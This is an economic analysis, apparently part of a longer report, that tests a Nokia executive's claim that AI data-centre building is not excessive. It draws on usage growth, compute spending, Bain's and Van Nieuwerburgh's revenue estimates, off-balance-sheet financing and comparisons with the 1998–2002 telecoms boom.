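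People who already use AI are also using more of it. The number of Copilot customers who pay by usage grew by more than 75 per cent in the third quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Use of paid credits for AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers, more than doubled. On Bedrock, the AWS service that gives companies access to models from several developers, the amount of text processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year.

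Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September, up from 950 a year before. Rijo reports net revenue retention of roughly 900 per cent, which suggests that existing customers, as a group, were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

Companies can take a long time to make full use of a new technology. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because they had to rearrange their buildings and working methods. AI use could similarly keep growing for years, even without new models, as companies connect the existing ones to their own data and train their staff.

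However, all of this growth happened while new models kept coming out, so it doesn't show how use would have grown without them. AI agents became much more useful as models improved, and newer models probably account for some of the extra use on GitHub.

### How much computing goes into new models

AI developers use most of their own computing power for research. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. Those figures don't fit well with the rest of its accounts. They add up to $12.1 billion, and the second quarter's computing bill was $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $4.7 billion, yet Tully writes that revenue had already overtaken computing costs by then.

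The $9.7 billion is therefore probably the whole computing bill for the half-year, with about $7.3 billion of it spent on research. Research would then be about 75 per cent of the total, compared with 80 per cent on Kahn's reading, so the conclusion is much the same. Epoch AI reached a similar result for OpenAI in 2024, when about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing bill was spent on research and development.

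The share for the whole industry is lower, because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Suppose they use 40 per cent of it and devote three-quarters of that, or 30 per cent of the total, to developing new models. If that work stopped, other uses would have to grow by 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep the existing chips busy. At the recent pace, this might take less than a year.

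Keeping new data centres busy as well would be much harder. At the current rate of growth in chip sales, the world's stock of AI computing power would be 16 times as large in three years, or 31 times as large if sales doubled now. If none of it were used for work on new models, other uses would have to grow 23-fold to fill it on the current path, or 44-fold if sales doubled. They would have to grow about 2.8-fold or 3.5-fold a year, respectively, for three years.

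Even that target may be too low, because companies keep finding ways to run the same model on fewer chips. Hood said that Microsoft's engineers had freed up capacity in the third quarter by making better use of its processors and storage. The number of questions and tasks would therefore have to grow faster than the computing power used to handle them.

Hotard's wording partly protects his claim, since he spoke of three years without a *release*. Developers could keep training models for internal use, so research might still use a lot of chips. But investors would be less willing to pay for research that produced nothing to sell for three years.

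### Do new models drive use?

Anthropic's third quarter is a possible test, because its newer models had disappointed some users while OpenAI's had impressed them. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent in three months, after growing by 144 per cent in the previous three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to this period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. He also mentions problems with data retention and claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

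This suggests that customers care about having the best model, but it is weaker evidence against Hotard than it looks. Customers who left Anthropic for OpenAI still needed accelerators, though in a different data centre. If no company released a better model for three years, nobody would switch to get one. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter is also still fast, since it would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

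Data centres already running would probably stay busy through three years without a new frontier model. Hotard makes the stronger suggestion that customers would keep wanting to build much faster. That would require people to find new uses for existing models at a rate so far reached only with regular releases of better ones.

Low revenue could be a bigger problem than low use. With no new frontier models, rivals would have three years to catch up with the best existing ones, and customers could choose between them on price. Jassy already expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years. According to Nolan, price cuts on new versions and contract discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Three years of such competition could leave accelerators fully used but bringing in much less than their owners had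 planned.

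## Does a shortage show that nobody is overbuilding?

A shortage doesn't rule out overbuilding, because it shows only that companies want more data centres now than they can get. Whether they are overbuilding depends on how much those data centres earn over the years they last. In 2000, makers of optical equipment had more orders than they could fill, and their sales collapsed the following year. Hotard would have a stronger case if he pointed out that finished AI data centres fill up quickly, unlike the fibre networks of 2000. But to pay for everything companies plan to build, AI will probably have to earn much more than its existing products can bring in.

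### How a full data centre can lose money

Hotard argues that customers can't be building too much, because they would build twice as fast if they could. This means they are building less than they want to, but they may still be building more than future revenue can pay for, because they may be overestimating that revenue.

Companies can easily make such mistakes because of the long delay between ordering equipment and earning money from it. A large data centre started at the end of 2026 will typically open in 2028. Its servers will then have until about 2033 to earn back their cost, and a queue for accelerators in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2031.

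A data centre can lose money even with every chip in use if rents fall. The Goldman Sachs estimate used earlier for the Port Washington site is that a gigawatt needs $11.6 billion of revenue a year to earn a 15 per cent return. Suppose a new one-gigawatt data centre earns that much in its first year, while accelerators are scarce. Over five years, its servers and network equipment cost $26 billion and its electricity about $4 billion. Five years' share of the construction cost adds $3 billion, bringing the total to $33 billion before interest and staff.

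| Change in rents each year | Revenue over five years | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $58 billion | $25 billion |
| Down 15% | $43 billion | $10 billion |
| Down 29% | $33 billion | Nothing |
| Down 40% | $27 billion | Minus $6 billion |

In all of these cases, customers use every chip all the time and the first year looks the same. A 29 per cent annual fall in rents isn't an especially gloomy assumption, since it is the rate in the earlier example of rents falling as newer chips improve. Scarcity has prevented that fall so far, so owners do well if the shortage lasts and much worse if it ends soon after they open.

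Competition between builders can also cause a shortage and overbuilding at the same time. Suppose five companies each expect to win 30 per cent of a market and build enough capacity to serve that share. Together they are building for 150 per cent of the market. Chips still run short, because all five order at once and each wants to build faster to get ahead of the others.

The shortage is some evidence for Hotard's view, since he would clearly be wrong if accelerators were piling up unsold. But shortages occur both in booms that last and in booms that are about to end, so they don't help much in telling the two apart.

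### Bain's estimate of $6 trillion a year

Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026), one of the two studies that Dina's article set against Hotard, estimates that AI will need revenue of about $6 trillion a year by 2031 to justify what companies are spending on it. Existing applications could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*, so new products would have to supply the other $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion.

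Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The industry doesn't have ten companies of that size, and even if it did, they would have to grow by about 55 per cent a year for five years to reach a combined $6 trillion.

Bain starts from expected spending on AI infrastructure, which could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 as data centres double in size and cost every 12 to 16 months, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026) reports that Bain puts 2026 spending by the four hyperscalers and Oracle at $780 billion, almost five times as much as three years earlier.

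The revenue figure is four times the spending figure. Bain used the same ratio a year earlier, when it matched $500 billion of yearly investment by 2030 with $2 trillion of revenue, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*. It therefore seems to assume that companies can afford to put about a quarter of their revenue into data centres:

revenue needed = yearly investment ÷ share of revenue that companies can invest

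The revenue needed depends heavily on that share. Companies would need $3.75 trillion in revenue if they could invest 40 per cent of it, and $3 trillion if they could invest 50 per cent. Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 49 per cent of its revenue, and the company was still very profitable. A company can invest that much while its sales are growing fast, since it is building for next year's customers, but this would be much harder to sustain once growth slowed.

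Goldman Sachs' figure also gives a lower answer. Suppose companies spent $1.5 trillion every year from 2027 to 2031, although Bain expects spending to reach that level only at the end of that period. At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, they would add almost 200 gigawatts to the 34 or so that exist. If each gigawatt needed $11.6 billion a year, the total would be about $2.7 trillion, less than half of Bain's figure.

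Bain may be counting more than the income of data centres. An AI developer has to pay its staff and make a profit as well as rent accelerators, so it must charge its customers more than it spends on computing. Even so, $6 trillion looks like the high end of what AI would need to earn. If the figure is $2.7 trillion instead, the gap that new products have to fill is smaller but still large, at $0.9 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

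New products may well fill a gap of that size, since five years is a long time in this industry. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, and AI agents became useful much more recently. Bain looks to autonomous systems and robotics for some of the money. In *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, the chapter that gives the estimate, Quinn (2026) argues that AI will have to open up new sources of growth as well as raise productivity. Bain is not sceptical about AI, which it calls "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes", and it sells advice to companies that want to use it.

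An earlier Bain forecast also gives Hotard a little support. In *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), Bain expected the industry's revenue in 2030 to be $800 billion less than it would need, even after counting the savings from AI. It based that estimate on investment of $500 billion a year. Five companies are on course to spend more than that in 2026, four years early, although some of their spending is on things like warehouses. Bain underestimated how quickly companies would build, and it may also be underestimating how quickly they will find customers.

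Companies don't have to spend $1.5 trillion in 2031. If revenue disappoints in 2028, they can cut their plans, and AI will then need to earn less than $6 trillion. But they can't get back the money they have already spent, and the suppliers who expanded to meet their orders will have unused factory capacity.

### Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $10.3 trillion

The other study, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), examines the cost of the American buildout and who is paying for it. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, presented it in September 2026 at a Brookings conference on economic policy. He estimates that investment in American AI data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of the country's GDP each year.

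He starts with the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus: $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for servers and network equipment. That comes to $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He then applies this cost to the projects he expects developers to complete, which total 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Companies will be paying for some of the later projects before the end of 2032.

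The 183 gigawatts alone would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion each. Early spending on the later projects and rising prices probably make up most of the difference. He estimates that the cost of a campus rises by about 4 per cent a year, according to *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, 许's Chinese summary of a podcast in which he discussed the paper.

Relative to the economy, this would be a bigger investment boom than the building of the canals, railways, power grid, highways or telecoms networks. How much bigger is less certain, because Van Nieuwerburgh has changed his figures for the older booms. In a draft from March 2026, he put the telecoms boom at 0.8 per cent of GDP a year and the railways at 2.4 per cent. By the time of the podcast, his figures were about 1.1 and 2.2 per cent. The AI buildout would be more than three times as large as the telecoms boom on either set of figures.

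But his total depends on a much faster pace of building than today's. Completing 183 gigawatts in eight years would mean opening 23 gigawatts a year in the United States alone, more than twice what Sightline's forecast implies for the whole world in 2026. Even if every data centre that opened in 2025 and 2026 were American, the remaining six years would have to average about 28 gigawatts a year, well beyond Hotard's doubling. The $10.3 trillion is the price of what developers have planned, so it isn't evidence that they are building too fast now.

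Many of the planned data centres will probably never be built. If the 183 gigawatts shrank by the same proportion as AEP Ohio's queue did under its new rules, about 80 would remain. Van Nieuwerburgh's unit cost is also higher than Epoch AI's. His $41 billion covers a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, which is equivalent to $49 billion per gigawatt available to the servers. At Epoch AI's $38 billion, the total cost would be about $8 trillion.

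The revenue needed matters more for Hotard's claim than the cost. Brown (2026) reports in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years, or roughly 9 per cent of American GDP, to earn a 10 per cent return. That is about $20 billion a year for each of the 183 gigawatts, far more than Goldman Sachs' estimate of $11.6 billion, even though Goldman assumes a higher return. Van Nieuwerburgh may be including costs outside the data centre or assuming that investors recover their money sooner.

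The comparison with American GDP makes the task look harder than it is, because American data centres serve customers all over the world. The $3.7 trillion is about 3 per cent of current world GDP, which would still be an extraordinary amount for an industry to add in six years.

Van Nieuwerburgh compared data centres to other kinds of real estate and told reporters, "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply." But 许 notes that he doesn't call the present boom a bubble. He and Hotard don't flatly contradict each other, since Van Nieuwerburgh is talking about the end of the boom and Hotard about its pace in 2026.

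His March draft also contains a point against Hotard's argument. If shortages keep developers from completing their projects, existing data centres may become more valuable because they face less competition. Scarce memory and electricity may therefore be protecting the industry from overbuilding. If both were plentiful and developers built twice as much, as Hotard imagines, rents would fall sooner and the risk would be greater.

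### What the spending implies about growth

A possible reply to both estimates is that AI will grow the economy enough to make the revenue achievable. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how much growth AI companies must expect for their investment to be justified. In their model, companies build data centres because they expect a technological boom to make each unit of capital more productive. The bigger the boom they expect, the more they invest, so Wachter and Wachter can infer the size of the expected boom from the investment.

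Their scenarios imply that AI would add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030 and make up 8 to 39 per cent of the economy. In an American economy of about $32 trillion, the extra output would be worth roughly $1.6 trillion to $19 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.7 trillion of revenue would be plausible towards the upper end of that range, but not at the bottom.

But this method has the same gap as Hotard's argument. It shows what companies must believe if they are investing sensibly, but those beliefs may be false. Estimates that don't start from investment can be far lower. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* contrasts the paper with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the tasks AI could help with and found a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over a decade. That would be worth about $220 billion a year, far too little to pay for the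 buildout. Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents were of much use, so it is probably too low.

### Debt outside the balance sheet

Van Nieuwerburgh worries most about debt that is hard to see. Investors use a company's balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes, to judge how much more it can safely borrow. Hyperscalers increasingly arrange for another company to own a data centre and borrow the money for it, while they rent the building. The debt then appears on the other company's balance sheet.

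His main example is Meta's Hyperion project, a data centre of about two gigawatts. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. The assets are worth about $30 billion, so the debt equals 90 per cent of their value. If that value fell by a tenth, the owners would lose their stake, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

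Meta will rent the campus for up to 20 years from 2029, under five leases of four years each. It can leave part or all of the campus whenever a lease ends. The owners would then sell the part it vacated, and if the price was below an agreed minimum, Meta would have to pay the difference. Accounting rules let Meta leave both the rent and this guarantee off its balance sheet for now.

The joint venture pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid if it had borrowed directly. Over the life of the debt, the difference adds more than $5 billion, which Meta will pay through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it as a software company and might value it less if it carried the debt of a property company.

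Hyperion is one of many such deals. Hyperscalers have signed about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets, according to Moody's figures in the March draft. 许 reports that structures like Hyperion's have about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold around half of it.

Meta has an excellent credit rating and still bears much of the risk in these deals, so the lenders are fairly safe unless Meta itself gets into trouble. The cost is also spread among many investors, so none of them has to bear all of it. Van Nieuwerburgh accepts that it is too early to speak of a danger to the whole financial system, but he wants better disclosure so that regulators can trace who would lose money.

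The deals weaken Hotard's inference, though. He treats his customers' eagerness to build as a sign that building makes sense. If outside lenders put up 90 per cent of the money for a campus and the commitments stay off the balance sheet, a company may want to build more than it would if investors could see the full cost.

### The telecoms boom of 1998–2002

Nokia's industry has already had a boom in which shortages and overbuilding occurred together. A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, and new carriers such as Level 3, Global Crossing and Qwest borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre across the country and under the oceans because they expected a huge increase in internet traffic. WorldCom, which ran one of the largest networks, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, found in 1998 that it was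 doubling about once a year.

Traffic that doubles every year is four times as large after two years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days is almost 160 times as large. A carrier that believed WorldCom and built accordingly would by then have had about 40 times as much capacity as it needed.

In 2000 the companies that supplied these carriers, directly or through other manufacturers, couldn't keep up with demand, which sounds a lot like Nokia's situation in 2026. Corning, the largest maker of glass fibre, had more orders than it could fill and was building new plants. JDS Uniphase, which made lasers and other optical components, told investors that it couldn't meet demand. Cisco had so much trouble getting parts for its routers and switches that it promised to buy large quantities in advance.

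Orders fell sharply within months. JDS Uniphase's quarterly sales fell 64 per cent, from $925 million at the end of 2000 to $329 million in the third quarter of 2001. It reported a loss of more than $50 billion for the year to June 2001, nearly all of it because companies it had bought at the height of the boom had lost most of their value. Cisco's sales fell by 30 per cent in a single quarter, to $4.7 billion. That May, it wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory, equal to almost half of that quarter's sales.

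Nortel, then the largest seller of optical systems, is the most uncomfortable comparison for Nokia. In January 2001 it expected its sales to grow by about 30 per cent that year. It halved the forecast in February and had withdrawn it by the end of March. Its sales fell by around 40 per cent. Nokia's forecast of 25 to 30 per cent growth in its network businesses in 2027 may rest on firmer orders, but Nortel also had plenty of orders when it made its forecast.

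The suppliers were right that they couldn't meet demand, but their sales ultimately depended on the carriers, which had hardly any traffic for their new networks. Common estimates in 2001 and 2002 were that less than 5 per cent of American long-distance fibre was in use. Some spare fibre was sensible, since adding strands costs little once a trench is open. But carriers also cut their prices steeply to fill their networks, and many couldn't pay their debts. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom followed in July.

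### How the AI boom differs

| | Telecoms boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly new carriers with large debts and small profits | Mostly very profitable hyperscalers, with more and more borrowing |
| Use of finished capacity | Less than 5% of long-distance fibre | Nearly all of it soon after opening, according to the cloud companies |
| Price of using it | Falling steeply | Steady or rising for older accelerators in 2026 |
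| Lifetime of the assets | Decades for fibre, less for the equipment at each end | Decades for buildings, about five years for servers |

The strongest point in Hotard's favour is that finished data centres are being used. In 2000 only the parts for new networks were scarce. The networks themselves were mostly empty, so no carrier had to pay extra for lack of capacity. In 2026 both parts and finished data centres are scarce, and Anthropic gave up its operating profit to get more computing power quickly.

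However, a busy accelerator isn't necessarily earning money. By the previous section's rough estimate, about 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power may go into developing new models, and investors fund much of that work. It keeps accelerators busy whether or not anyone will later pay enough for the models. Overbuilding would therefore be harder to spot than in 2001, when people could count the unused fibres.

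The builders' finances are stronger than the carriers' were, too. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large, profitable businesses, so a bad investment in data centres would hurt them without bankrupting them. Many of the carriers had little except their networks. The difference is shrinking as three of the four spend more cash than they bring in and move debt into projects like Hyperion.

Lending by suppliers looks similar in the two booms. Lucent, another American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and lost money when some of those customers failed. Amazon, Google and Broadcom now help finance Anthropic, which uses their chips and data centres. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, more than four and a half quarters of its revenue. Cisco's commitments to its suppliers were tiny by comparison. However,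 much of Nvidia's total may be safe if customers have signed firm contracts for the products.

The short life of servers makes AI data centres riskier than fibre. Suppose a carrier used 5 per cent of its fibre and traffic doubled every year. The network would be full in a little over four years, and the fibre would still have decades of use left. An AI data centre in the same position would fill up just as its servers were wearing out or becoming obsolete. Its owner would still have a good building and power connection but would have to replace most of the equipment.

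The short life of servers is some consolation for the industry as a whole, because companies can work off a surplus within a few years by not replacing them. Empty fibre held down prices for much longer. A company that has built too much would still lose most of its money, but the next builder wouldn't have to wait as long for rents to recover.

### Hotard's comparison with the 1990s

Hotard made the same comparison between AI and the internet of the 1990s in October 2025. "Even if there's a bubble, a trough, we'll look to the longer-term trends," he said in Reuters' *Nokia CEO compares AI rush to the 1990s internet era* (2025). More than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey that month thought AI shares were already in a bubble.

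He is right that the long-term trend continued. People who predicted in 2000 that the world would need far more network capacity were correct. Internet traffic kept growing through the slump, and cheap fibre later helped video and cloud services to spread.

Most of the suppliers did much less well, and their history shows that people who invest in a sound trend at the wrong time can lose nearly everything. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined business ten years later. Even Cisco's share price took more than 25 years to return to its March 2000 peak, although the company had plenty of cash and stayed profitable for most of the slump.

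The comparison also undermines what Hotard said a year later. If AI resembles the internet of the 1990s, it may well go through a period of overbuilding, as his remark about a trough allows, so his optimism about the long run doesn't show that nobody is overbuilding in 2026. His view makes more sense as a policy for Nokia, which gets only about 12 per cent of its sales from AI and cloud customers and could probably wait out a slump. JDS Uniphase lacked that protection because its main customers were equipment makers like Nortel and Lucent, whose sales depended on the carriers that had overbuilt.

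### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply within weeks of Hotard's podcast. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent and ended about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November level.

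The falls show that many investors don't share Hotard's confidence, even though they knew about the shortages. But the falls don't measure how many data centres stand empty or what customers pay for them. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors had several worries at once. Some doubted that AI spending would pay off, which is a worry about overbuilding. Others feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

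Falls in share prices have been both good and bad warnings before. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, about nine months before JDS Uniphase's sales did, so investors who sold early were right. But the index had also fallen by about 30 per cent between July and October 1998, and it then more than tripled. The drop in autumn 2026 was smaller than the 1998 fall.

Falling share prices can still slow data centre building. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers that need to raise money will get less for each share they sell, and lenders may ask for higher interest. Some customers might then cancel their orders, which would ease the shortage even if no new memory factories were built.

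In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, about two and a half times as much as Bank of America counted for 2025 and equal to roughly 40 per cent of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend on long-lived assets.

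The warning was about how far the damage would spread if AI revenue disappointed. It wasn't a prediction that this would happen, because a central bank has to warn about dangerous events even when they are unlikely. It fits with Van Nieuwerburgh's concern about hidden debt. Both would apply even if Hotard were right about the present pace, because a company with a useful data centre can still go bankrupt if its loans fall due before enough customers arrive.

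Rents for older accelerators would probably show overbuilding earlier and more clearly than share prices or order books. If those rents began to fall by much more than 30 per cent a year while suppliers still reported shortages, the industry would be in much the same position as telecoms carriers were in 2000.
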